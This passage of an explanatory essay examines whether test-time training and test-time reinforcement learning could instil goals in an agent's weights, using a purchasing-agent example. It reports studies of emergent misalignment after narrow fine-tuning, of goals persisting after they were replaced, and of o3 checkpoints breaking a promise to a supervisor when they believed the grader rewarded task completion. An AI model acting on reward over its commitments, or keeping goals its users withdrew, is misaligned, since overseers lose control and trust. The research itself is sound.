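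The proposed solution is to scale each update by the chunk's relevance to the user's question. This works when the question is available as the model processes the history. But the agent would have to recognise the importance of a standing instruction long before the bracket quotations arrive.

### Training on its own purchases

TTT-E2E also trains on the tokens it generates. Once they fill a batch, the model takes a gradient step on them and continues with the updated weights. An agent using this method therefore makes later decisions with weights trained on its earlier ones.

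Tandon and colleagues checked this by giving the 3-billion-parameter model 8,000 tokens from a book and having it write 8,000 more, which takes eight such steps. A separate language model predicted the resulting text better than text from a transformer with full attention, and the researchers read about 20 samples and found them reasonable. Luo and colleagues extended the test to 128,000 tokens, of which the model wrote 105 batches. They compared the model with a copy that read its own output but discarded the updates. The two gave similar results over the length of the original test and then diverged. By the end, keeping the updates had raised the loss on human-written text by 3.01 nats in a model with 125 million parameters, 6.00 nats with 760 million and 0.40 nats with 3 billion. The smallest model's output had become almost entirely repetitive.

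The damage came from feedback, in which updates to the model changed the text it wrote and trained on next. In the two smaller models, more than 98% of the damage disappeared when a frozen copy of the starting model wrote the text and the other copy only trained on it, so model-written text was fairly harmless as training data without that feedback.

Each block that TTT-E2E updates also contains a second MLP that stays fixed during use, to protect knowledge from pretraining. In a purchasing agent, this fixed MLP could also preserve trained dispositions, such as following instructions or refusing certain orders. But both MLPs contribute to the same output, so a large enough change in the updated one can outweigh the fixed one. The 3-billion-parameter model's predictions got worse even though it has this second MLP.

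Whether the same feedback could entrench a purchasing policy is a matter of inference, because nobody has tested it. Suppose the agent chooses the cleaner supplier with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is a single fast weight. Training on a clean purchase changes z by η(1 − p), and training on a cheap one changes it by −ηp. If the agent picks at random according to these probabilities, the expected change is

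p · η(1 − p) − (1 − p) · ηp = 0

Individual purchases still push the policy one way or the other, but these changes cancel out on average. If the agent always picks the more probable option, the changes accumulate. With p starting at 0.6 and η at 0.5, a much larger step than a real model would take, ten purchases raise p to about 0.85. Starting at 0.4, the same process would strengthen the agent's preference for the cheaper supplier. Most systems generate text in a way that falls between these extremes, since they exclude the least probable tokens. Luo and colleagues excluded these tokens in their main experiments, and when they stopped, the damage in the smallest model fell from 3.01 to 1.45 nats.

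The formula also shows why an instruction would not easily pass from the prompt into the policy. While the instruction is in the attention window, the agent may choose the cleaner supplier with probability 0.99, and each such purchase then changes z by only 0.01η, because the fast weights change least when attention already makes the choice likely. Entrenchment would mostly begin after the instruction has left the window, and only if the agent still leans towards clean suppliers then, perhaps because its recent purchases are still visible. From then on, every purchase would be a training example made up of a set of quotations followed by a choice, so the agent would not need a question about emissions to bring the preference back.

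A purchasing agent reads far more than it writes, which should protect it from general collapse. In one of Luo and colleagues' experiments, replacing 21 of the 105 generated batches with evenly spaced human-written ones cut the damage by about 93%. Catalogues and invoices would supply such text, but they rarely show anyone choosing between two suppliers, so they might preserve the agent's language without correcting a drift in its choices.

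In the closest experiment, Luo and colleagues had Qwen3-4B complete 900 tasks in a simulated online shop while training a small set of added weights on its own actions. The changes to these weights carried over from one task to the next. The model's average score rose from 0.33 to 0.44, but the share of purchases that met every requirement fell from 16.0% to 10.5%. When a frozen copy chose the actions and the model only trained on them, that share was 18.0%. Training on its own choices apparently made the agent better at finding roughly suitable products but worse at finding exactly the right one. Because each task had its own goal, the experiment shows that this feedback can change purchasing behaviour, but not that it can preserve a particular employee's preference.

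If the preference did become entrenched in this way, it would be a new disposition. It might continue after the employee withdrew the instruction, because the withdrawal would be in the attention window while the fast weights still favoured clean suppliers. Resetting the fast weights more often would limit this. In the smallest model, a reset after every eight batches removed 94% of the damage from self-training but kept only 44% of the benefit of training on human-written text. In the purchasing agent, frequent resets would also erase whatever the fast weights had stored from the original instruction.

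## The same material in a prompt and in the weights: experiments with ordinary language models

The direct way to test whether fast weights can hold a goal would be to give a goal to a language model with TTT layers or a neural memory, wait until the instruction has left the attention window, and see whether the model still pursues it. Nobody appears to have published this experiment. The closest is Waide and Lieck's X-Maze, where a small agent trained for the task carried out instructions that remained only in its memory. Behrouz and colleagues tested Titans on language, recall, forecasting and DNA sequences, but none of these tasks gives the model a goal to adopt.

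*Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) tests an earlier step, whether a small Titans memory can use the facts it has stored. With 10, 25 or 50 facts, the training loss indicated that the memory had learned all of them. But it was right only 0% to 40% of the time when completing a fact freely, depending on the number of facts, and 45% to 85% of the time on multiple-choice questions. The paper attributes this to interference between facts stored in the same weights.

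Ordinary language models can stand in for models with test-time training layers, because researchers can put the same material either in the prompt or, through fine-tuning, in the weights. If a model behaves the same way in both cases, gradient descent probably adds little of its own. If it behaves differently, the learning rule is only one possible cause, since the two cases also differ in when the model takes in the material, where it is stored and how long it lasts. Neither case involves a goal learned by gradient descent during inference, and most of the experiments use facts or bad advice rather than goals.

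### Facts learned by reading and by fine-tuning

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in its prompt or through fine-tuning. One set contained 3,600 one-sentence descriptions of fictional celebrities. For some celebrities, the name always came before the description, and the model was tested on the reverse: it had to pick the name that matched a given description. It got nearly every answer right with the whole set in its context, but almost none after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because it always picked a name that had followed a description in its training examples.

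The size of the gap depended on the material. In a set of 2,200 short articles about an invented hierarchy of 110 categories, fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, perhaps because other facts in the articles supported the same conclusions. For categories about which the articles stated only one fact, reading the articles in the prompt had almost no advantage over fine-tuning.

Plain fine-tuning seems to store a fact without letting the model use what follows from it. Lampinen and colleagues had a model read the training material and write out what followed from it, then added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on the larger set did about as well as putting the original material in the prompt, and in many cases better. The reversed facts could be stored in the weights, but only after the model had worked them out in context.

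Suppose the employee tells the purchasing agent that Norwell is the cleanest supplier of brackets. An agent with that sentence in its context can use it both when asked about Norwell and when asked which supplier is cleanest. An agent fine-tuned on the sentence may be able to use it only when asked about Norwell. A goal has to guide choices from many starting points, so in this respect it is better to put the goal in the prompt.

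Other comparisons are more favourable to fine-tuning. Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, pointed out that earlier studies had compared models of different sizes. They tested both methods on the same models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, with the same number of examples, and found that fine-tuned models can generalise well to data unlike their training examples. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models learned artificial languages, each defined by a grammar. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning beat learning from context in most models. Fine-tuned models also performed similarly whatever their size or family, while performance varied widely when models learned from context.

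On this evidence, fine-tuning is good at picking up a regularity that many examples share, and context is better for combining things that a text states once. The employee's instruction is stated only once, whereas an agent training on its own choices would learn from the regularity in a long record of low-emission purchases.

### How far a narrow behaviour spreads

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that had security flaws. The model also gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this broad effect of narrow fine-tuning *emergent misalignment*. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduces the effect and extends it to bad advice in other fields, again with 6,000 requests in each. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

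The misalignment spreads unevenly across questions. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each of 822 questions lay from the fine-tuning data in the original model's activations. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions further from the data tended to draw less misaligned answers, with an average correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) describes a similar pattern in OLMo 3 7B after fine-tuning on wrong career advice. Questions about safety and harm, which were closest to the training data, generally drew the most misaligned answers, but some questions about worldview and everyday relationships also drew many.

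Li, Dai and colleagues then compared two kinds of prompt with fine-tuning on insecure code, using four models and a broader set of 2,000 questions.

| Source of the behaviour | Average correlation with distance | Range across the four models | Average misalignment, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on insecure code | −0.75 | −0.86 to −0.64 | 27.7 |
| System prompt to act evil | −0.08 | −0.66 to +0.69 | 49.9 |
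| Eight examples of evil answers | +0.43 | −0.01 to +0.77 | 17.5 |

They conclude that fine-tuning generalises from its data, while a prompt induces something more like a general persona. But the averages hide large differences between models. Under the evil system prompt, Olmo showed almost the same pattern as after fine-tuning, and Gemma showed the reverse. The three conditions also differed in content. Distance was measured from the insecure code, which neither prompt contained, so there was little reason to expect a prompt's effect to fade with distance from it. The differences in behaviour shown in the table could therefore come from the content and not from whether the model was prompted or fine-tuned.

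The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the format of the training examples. When the same researchers kept the content but changed the format, for instance by turning bad medical advice into code, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

How the material is presented matters at least as much in a prompt as in training. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) put eight harmful answers about finance or extreme sports into a model's context, either as examples of how the assistant responds or as documents to consult, and then asked it 64 general questions. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the examples produced misaligned answers 30 to 32 percentage points more often than the documents, which had almost no effect. Adding a request to continue in the same style raised the rate for documents from 0% to 68%. The same request attached to safe advice produced no misalignment, so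 the effect needed both the harmful content and an invitation to continue it.

GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 showed no such effect. In susceptible models, the effect of a prompt depends on whether the model treats the text as a pattern to follow or as information to assess. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't allow for that distinction, because it trains the model to reproduce the answers. TTT-E2E might fall in between, because it trains even on passages that a document quotes only as evidence, but uses the surrounding text to predict them. It could therefore learn to predict bad advice in that context without becoming more likely to give it.

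A behaviour trained into the weights can still depend on the prompt. Zhao and Wu (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied 120 fine-tuned models, covering four behaviours and 15 training contexts, such as a persona or a system prompt. Some behaviours appeared only in the context where the model had learned them, while others spread to new contexts. A confined behaviour has one defining feature of a trained goal, because it comes from training, and one of a prompted goal, because it depends on the current input.

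### Resisting a contrary instruction

Liu, Wang and colleagues also tested how easily an instruction could cancel what the model had picked up from its context. Two kinds of request to continue the harmful pattern produced misaligned answers 40% to 56% of the time. When they added a system message marking the harmful text as untrusted evidence, none of the 105 answers in each condition were misaligned.

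Fine-tuning may weaken the control that prompts have over a model. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares the questionnaire answers of models playing various personas before and after fine-tuning on harmful data. After fine-tuning, repeated answers to the same question under the same persona became less stable, and the paper argues that the persona in the prompt constrained the answers less. Fine-tuning can also instil material that a model has reason to doubt, because a gradient step makes a text more probable whether or not the model would rate it as credible. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), a Llama model rated many documents containing invented facts as highly likely to be machine-written, yet fine-tuning on those documents still changed what it treated as true.

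People who associate trained goals with persistence would expect this result, but the experiments used different models and material, so they don't measure how much the learning rule contributes. A goal can also persist without a change in the weights. In Menon and colleagues' stock-trading experiment, two of the models kept pursuing a prompted goal after it was replaced.

### Preferred outcomes and effort

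*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) reports an experiment that gives reason to question the common assumption that goals from training motivate a system more than goals from a prompt do. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a 2026 forum post, summarises the experiment for a general audience. Zhou and Ackerman asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving different numbers of people or animals, or passing different policies. The choices were coherent, in that a ranking fitted to some of a model's choices predicted about 94% of the others.

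The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese texts into English. The prompt described each task as a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. The researchers varied whether that outcome came from the top or the bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three other language models compared the results without knowing what the prompt had promised. The researchers also used the same tasks to test other cues.

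| Difference between the two prompts | Share of comparisons won by the first | Clear improvements, out of 28 model-task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 |
| Appeal to make the greatest possible effort or no appeal | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% | Not applicable |

Zhou and Ackerman ruled out several simple explanations. Larger differences in preference did not produce larger differences in quality. The models had room to improve, since the appeal for effort easily beat the baseline and the preferred outcomes did not. Letting the models reason before writing essays did not help. The appeal succeeded partly because of how the researchers chose the tasks. They found that a similar appeal made no difference on standard science, mathematics and coding tests, then chose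 tasks on which it worked. That choice doesn't explain why the preferred outcomes had no effect.

Nothing in the prompts told the models which outcomes to prefer, so those preferences presumably came from training. The appeal and the role came from the prompt. In this experiment, the prompt changed the quality of the work and the preferences from training did not. This does not show that prompted goals motivate models more than trained ones, because the appeal works only if training has taught the models to follow instructions. Also, a preference that affects choices between described outcomes but not the model's work may influence behaviour in too few situations to count as a goal. The harmful outcomes did affect the work, probably because safety training had given the models an aversion to them, and that aversion is a better candidate for a trained goal.

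The experiment implies that an absorbed goal does not necessarily motivate a model just because it is stored in the weights. If the purchasing agent says late in the session that it prefers low emissions, a researcher would still need to check whether it acts on that preference, for example by counting how many suppliers it contacts about missing emissions figures.

Other studies have also found that elicited preferences don't reliably predict behaviour. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that preferences fitted to models' answers mispredicted what the models did in the final round of economic games, most consistently with regard to the models' own payoff. Poor planning can't explain the mismatch, because the final round leaves nothing to plan for.

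Newer models, however, sometimes try harder for outcomes they prefer. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to send a small sum in bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error. The models made more attempts for recipients they had rated more highly, with correlations of 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The experiment was exploratory and compared fewer than 20 recipients, so the lowest correlation could easily be due to chance.

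In another of their tests, models estimated the number of spots on all living giraffes after learning that an answer on one side of a threshold would send money to a good cause. Most models were somewhat biased towards the answer that helped the cause. In both tests, the model could bring about the outcome directly, by trying again or by naming a different number. Zhou and Ackerman's models could bring it about only by writing well enough to win a competition, and they may not have treated the promised outcome as something their writing could affect.

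### The objection from reported motivation

A commenter on *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that models had already shown preferences that drive behaviour, citing *Motivation in Large Language Models* (Nahum, Sklar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, to rate how motivated they were to do each of about 1,300 tasks, on a scale of 0 to 100. In separate sessions, the models chose between pairs of tasks, seeing each pair twice. When a model chose the same task both times, it had rated that task 12 points higher than the other on average. The ratings also had a correlation of 0.33 with the quality of the models' work.

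One of the researchers behind the post replied that Nahum and colleagues had varied the task, while the new experiment varied only the outcome. A model that reports high motivation for a task may be predicting that it will do the task well. The motivation study gives some support to this reading. The models' ratings had two components, roughly wanting to do a task and being able to do it, and the tasks included some that no model could finish, such as counting to a billion. In the choice experiment, the researchers also stopped each model once it named its choice, so it never had to do the task it chose.

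The two studies agree more than the objection suggests. Nahum and colleagues found that promising a model $1,000 made it more likely to choose a task, but these incentives had mixed effects on the quality of its work. Telling a model that the task was meaningless reliably made the work worse. In both studies, descriptions of what the work would achieve lowered a model's effort more easily than they raised it.

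Another commenter suspected that the models could tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes had changed the quality of the models' work in the same kind of prompt, and that their written reasoning rarely showed such suspicion. This only partly answers the objection, because a model trained to avoid harm might react to a harmful outcome even if it thought the scenario was fake.

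### Examples, steps and unprepared weights

Fine-tuning usually involves far more material than a prompt. The misalignment experiments used 6,000 examples for fine-tuning and eight in context. *Open Character Training* (2025) compares characters set by a system prompt with characters trained into the weights, by telling each model to stop role-playing, but the training used about 8 million tokens per character on average. If a trained behaviour spreads further or resists instructions better than a prompted one, the reason may be the larger amount of material. Adding more examples to the prompt would not necessarily make the comparison fair. In Gemini, the harmful finance examples had the strongest effect when there were two to eight of them, and the effect weakened in longer contexts as the model refused more often.

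In the experiments on facts, Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 to 1,000 steps. For the largest datasets, they put only an eighth of the documents into the context, because longer contexts caused interference. The model still did better with documents in context than after fine-tuning, so too little training is unlikely to explain why fine-tuning did worse. Too much training might be part of the reason, since the fine-tuned model had become fixated on names it had seen as answers.

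The starting weights also differ. Pretraining extensively trains a language model to use its context, but not to use the result of a gradient step on a new text. The outer loop in TTT-E2E does train the model to use such updates. A fine-tuned model's failure to reverse a fact is therefore weak evidence that fast weights would fail too.

A fairer comparison would present the employee's instruction once to an instruction-trained model like TTT-E2E, then test its purchases both while the instruction is still in the attention window and when only the fast weights retain it. A copy of the model pretrained without the inner loop could take the same gradient steps on the same text. Since the text, the number of steps and the timing would be the same, any difference between the two models once the instruction had left the window would come mainly from how their starting weights were prepared.

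## Learning from reward during use: test-time reinforcement learning

The inner losses described so far measure an error, either in matching values to keys or in predicting the next token. *Reinforcement learning* instead trains a model on its own attempts at a task. It gives each attempt a score, the *reward*, and makes high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers normally do this before release, but some methods do it on the problems that users want solved. These methods update a language model's ordinary weights, or small sets of weights added to it, rather than the hidden state of a TTT layer. No outer loop has prepared the model for these updates.

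### Rewarding agreement

Test problems come without answers, so *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a vote among the model's own attempts instead. For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions, and the most common final answer counts as correct. Solutions that reach this answer get a reward of 1, and the others get 0. A gradient step based on 32 of the solutions makes the rewarded ones more probable. The process then repeats with a new vote.

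Test-time reinforcement learning raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on AIME 2024, a set of competition mathematics problems, from 12.9% to 40.2%. The model's average over four benchmarks rose from 31.1% to 54.9%, although it got slightly worse at graduate-level science questions. Training on one benchmark also improved its scores on the others.

The trained models could even be more accurate than the majority votes they had started from. On another set of competition problems, single answers from a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters were more than 20 points more accurate than the original model's majority vote. As a model's answers improve during training, its majority votes become more accurate, and so do the rewards based on them.

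The votes don't have to be right very often for most of the rewards to be correct. At the start of training on AIME, only 37% of the winning answers were correct, but 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the right answer is 15, the vote picks 12, and another attempt gives 40. That attempt gets a reward of 0, as it would have if the vote had picked 15. This happens often when a model's wrong answers are widely scattered. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks at whole batches of questions, where errors in the reward can cancel out if they push the weights in different directions.

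The method works less well when the model has too little prior knowledge. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the smaller model's accuracy rose from 25.9% to 71.2% at the easiest difficulty level, but only from 22.3% to 39.2% at the hardest. Its solutions to the easiest problems shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620. Since the limit was 3,072 tokens, some of the gain may have come from more solutions finishing within the limit.

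### Five votes out of eight

Suppose a program asks the purchasing agent eight times which of two suppliers should get an order, and the agent picks the cleaner one five times. The vote makes that the correct answer, so the rewards are five 1s and three 0s. Zuo and colleagues used an algorithm called GRPO, which turns each reward r into an *advantage*:

A = (r − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

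The mean is 0.625 and the standard deviation is √(0.625 × 0.375), or about 0.484. Each choice of the cleaner supplier has an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ +0.77, and each choice of the cheaper one has an advantage of (0 − 0.625)/0.484 ≈ −1.29. The update multiplies each advantage by the gradient of the log-probability of that choice, so choices with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage become less probable.

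As in the earlier example of an agent training on its own purchases, let a single weight z set the probability of choosing the cleaner supplier, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The gradient of the log-probability is 1 − p for a clean choice and −p for a cheap one. Averaged over the eight attempts, the change in z is

η[5 × 0.77 × (1 − p) + 3 × 1.29 × p]/8 ≈ 0.48η

If p starts at 62.5% and η is 0.5, one step raises it to about 68%, so the common answer is more likely to win the next vote too.

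Emissions play no part in this calculation, so if the cheaper supplier had won five votes to three, z would have moved just as far in the other direction. If all eight attempts agree, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and z doesn't change. If the employee's instruction is still in the prompt and makes the agent choose the cleaner supplier 99% of the time, about 92% of groups of eight will be unanimous. The vote, like next-token training, therefore stores very little of a preference that the prompt already enforces.

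### Strengthening a tendency or creating one

On individual questions, the vote mostly strengthens the answers the model already favours. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) argues that methods whose rewards come from the model itself all sharpen its initial distribution of answers. This helps when the model's confidence matches its accuracy, but reinforces its errors when it doesn't. In *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026) found that such training also tends to amplify whichever behaviour already dominates, whether refusing or complying.

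If there are two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, taking more samples only makes the wrong one more certain to win the vote. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, conclude that a wrong majority of this kind generally can't be detected without outside information. According to *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026), encouraging the model to vary its answers can keep the right answer among the samples, but can't move it into the lead if the method treats all answers alike.

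When two answers start out almost level, however, the initial tendency doesn't settle which one wins. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, worked out the probabilities. In their simplest case, each answer has its own adjustable score, called a logit, and the leader starts ahead by a small gap ζ. For small step sizes η, the runner-up wins with a probability of approximately

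P(Y > ζ/(σ√η))

where Y is a standard normal random number and σ measures the accumulated noise of the votes. In one simulated question with two close leaders, the runner-up won 30% of the time. In real models, the answers share weights, so training on less popular answers can also shift the balance between the leaders.

Once one answer has a large lead, it is very hard to reverse. Hwang and colleagues counted a question as decided when one answer reached a probability of 95%. They continued training on 1,792 decided questions, and no other answer took the lead on any of them. Two identical purchasing agents with nearly balanced preferences could therefore become firmly committed to different suppliers because of a few early samples.

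Long training can also produce behaviour that looks new. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model after 846 steps of majority-vote training on science questions. Asked about dissolving sucrose in water, the model correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about the speed of a wheel. Because all its attempts gave the same answer, they received the full reward.

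*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports a similar collapse, in which a model wrote essentially random text followed by nearly the same answer to every question. The damage was narrower in *Co-rewarding* (2025), where models that had collapsed on mathematics under majority voting did about as well as before on programming and general knowledge. This may be because the training had mainly corrupted the final answer and left the reasoning largely intact.

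The original model probably didn't answer 0 most often when asked about grams of sugar, so sharpening its answers to each question separately doesn't explain this behaviour well. A more plausible explanation is that an answer that won the vote on some questions spread to others through the shared weights. A goal would require this consistency across varied questions, but a simple habit of writing 0 would also produce it.

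### Training 100,000 numbers

Reward training can change a model's behaviour by adjusting very few weights. In *Label-Free Steering*, Vakada, Li and Ji (2026) froze a model with about 7 billion parameters and added a trainable bias of 3,584 numbers to the MLP output in each of its 28 layers, for a total of 100,352 numbers. Each layer's bias is the same for every token of every problem. They trained these biases on MATH-500 with majority-vote rewards and then tested the model on the same problems.

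| MATH-500 accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, single answer | 45.9% | 56.0% |
| Original model, majority vote | 73.4% | 65.5% |
| Biases trained on votes | 76.7% | 79.5% |
| Biases trained on true answers | 75.5% | 77.3% |
| All weights trained on votes | 77.0% | 83.8% |
| All weights trained on true answers | 87.9% | 85.1% |

The general model reached 76.67% with a single answer per problem, only slightly better than the original model's majority vote. Most of its gain therefore came from doing in one attempt what had previously taken many. True answers improved the general model a lot when all its weights could change, but didn't help when only the biases could. This suggests that changing the biases mainly brought out abilities the model already had.

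Vakada and colleagues then froze the trained biases and tested them on 4,500 other problems from the same collection. Accuracy rose from 46.3% to 70.9% for the general model and from 52.5% to 75.4% for the mathematics model. Memorised answers to the original 500 problems could not have produced these gains, so the biases must have captured something that also applies to other problems, as a goal would have to.

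The model may still have carried over a way of working rather than a goal. The biases could make it reason in a more orderly way, or give its answer in the expected format. When Vakada and colleagues used the same method on questions about diagrams, part of the improvement came from answers that the scoring program could now read. On a visual mathematics test, the trained model answered 0 to all 49 questions about age differences. On an audio test, about two thirds of the improvement came from one type of question, which asked the model to count speech sounds.

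Researchers could also test for a trained goal by giving the model a different task, such as translating a mathematics problem into French without solving it. If the biases made the model solve the problem anyway, that would be better evidence of a goal than higher accuracy on more mathematics problems, though the behavior could still be a habit.

### A score set by the task

Some problems have no known best answer, but their answers are easy to score. For example, a program can time a piece of code even if no one knows how fast the code could be. In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on one such problem at a time, updating only a small set of added matrices. A run took 50 steps and cost about $500. In each step, the model made 512 attempts, often starting from promising earlier solutions, and a program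 scored them.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but here only the best solution matters. The method therefore gives an attempt with score R the weight

w = e^(βR) / (average of e^(βR) over the attempts)

and an advantage of w − 1, less a penalty for moving away from the original model. The larger β is, the more the best attempts dominate. Suppose seven of eight attempts produce the same solution, with a score of 1, and the eighth produces a different one, with a score of 2. With β at 2 and no penalty, the two kinds of reward have opposite effects.

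| Attempt | Advantage from a majority vote | Advantage from the task's score |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the seven identical solutions | +0.38 | −0.44 |
| The different, better solution | −2.65 | +3.11 |

Rewarding answers by vote suppresses rare discoveries, even when they are better than the common answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes more generally that agreement among a model's answers does not independently guarantee that they are correct. A score based on measured running time reinforces faster code regardless of how many attempts produced it.

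The method improved on the best results known at the time for several problems. On Erdős' minimum overlap problem, a question about how evenly one can split a set of numbers, it lowered the upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. Its code for a matrix operation ran in 1,161 microseconds on one type of chip, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. It would have come first in two past programming contests. However, it fell short of the record on another mathematical problem and did not clearly beat the best human code on a second chip task.

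This success came from reusing earlier solutions as well as from training. In a comparison on the matrix operation, the complete method reached a runtime of 1,203 microseconds. The model reached 2,061 when building on earlier solutions without weight updates, 5,274 with weight updates but starting from scratch every time, and 5,352 with neither. Training for average reward while reusing solutions gave 1,986, only slightly better than reuse without training, so most of the benefit of training depended on favouring the best attempts.

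A task's score can also fail to measure what people want. The same method produced better results on a benchmark for cleaning up gene-activity data, but an expert reviewer warned that such improvements may not lead to new biological insights.

In this system, the prompt describes the problem at every attempt, so the model always has a prompted goal, and the updates may just make it better at achieving that goal. To find out whether the updates also instilled a goal, researchers could ask the trained model for readable code, without mentioning speed, and check whether it still sacrifices readability for speed. Yuksekgonul and colleagues did not need this test because they regard the trained model as only a means to a single good solution.

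### What reward adds to prediction

Next-token training on a model's own output raises the log-probability of whatever the model wrote. Reinforcement learning in these methods multiplies the same gradient by the advantage, which can be large, small or negative, so the consequences of an action determine whether the model becomes more likely to repeat it.

Suppose the purchasing agent chooses at random according to p and makes eight attempts before each update. The table gives the average change in z for an agent that initially leans towards the cheaper supplier and for one that initially leans towards the cleaner one. In the last row, a program gives a reward of 1 for every clean purchase and 0 for every cheap one, and GRPO normalises the rewards as before.

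| Training signal | Cleaner supplier chosen 40% of the time | Cleaner supplier chosen 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting its own choices | 0 | 0 |
| Majority vote | −0.17η | +0.17η |
| Reward for clean purchases | +0.45η | +0.45η |

Prediction produces no consistent change, the vote reinforces the agent's existing preference, and the outside reward reinforces clean purchases whatever that preference is. Only the outside reward can reliably turn an agent that prefers cheap suppliers into one that prefers clean ones. But an agent that never tries the cleaner supplier would learn nothing from it, because there would be no clean purchases to reward.

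The table also shows where a goal's content comes from. With the outside reward, it comes from whoever wrote the scoring program, and the employee's sentence has an effect only if someone translates it into a score. A goal learned this way isn't an absorbed goal, because it doesn't come from the input. It resembles a trained goal, except that the agent learns it during use. With the vote, the input and the agent's existing tendencies together determine the content, so a preference learned from voting on a user's question is closer to an absorbed goal.

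### Whether the system aims at its reward

If an agent trained to buy from clean suppliers has a goal, that goal could be low emissions, the reward itself, or something else that usually accompanies the reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that people too readily assume it is the reward. Suppose a trainer presses a button that delivers reward whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens whatever led the robot to do so, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up, but the robot need not care about the button.

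Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, and one objection is that it should therefore favour systems that pursue reward. Turner answers that it selects just as strongly for systems that pursue anything that reliably goes with reward. If the only rewarded destination is also the only red object, an agent that seeks red objects does as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that primarily aim at it. Turner makes a similar argument about loss signals, which is consistent with the earlier conclusion that a low inner loss is a poor candidate for a TTT model's goal.

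Newer evidence shows that language models can nevertheless learn to act on what they believe will earn reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each version on invented documents in which the grader, the program that scores the model, rewarded completing tasks over honesty. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents in which the grader rewarded honesty over completing tasks. They then gave both copies a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

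| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version adapted its behaviour to its beliefs about the grader far more than the early version did. This counts against a simple reading of Turner's argument, on which reward would only ever shape habits. But Turner allowed that reward could become a goal if an agent already made decisions for the sake of reward, since training would then strengthen that motive. Turner also had not analysed the effect of pretraining on text, from which language models can learn about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. The experiment doesn't show whether approval is the model's final goal or a means to another one.

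A forum post, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex continues even when it no longer serves the purpose it was rewarded for, while a system that pursues reward changes its behaviour when it learns that something else will be rewarded. The model that always answered 0 could be tested for this difference if it learned that zeros would no longer count in the vote. If its answer were a reflex, it would keep answering 0 until further training removed the reflex, but if it aimed at agreement, it would look for another answer on which its attempts could agree.

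The same approach would work for a purchasing agent that had received rewards for clean purchases. Researchers could change its beliefs about the scoring program, as Højmark and colleagues did, so that it expected rewards for low prices while the employee still wanted low emissions. If the agent switched to the cheaper supplier, its goal was probably the reward. If it kept buying clean brackets, it might care about emissions or just have a habit of choosing certain suppliers. Giving it new suppliers, whose emissions it had to look up, would help distinguish these two explanations.

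## Keeping the updated weights after the session

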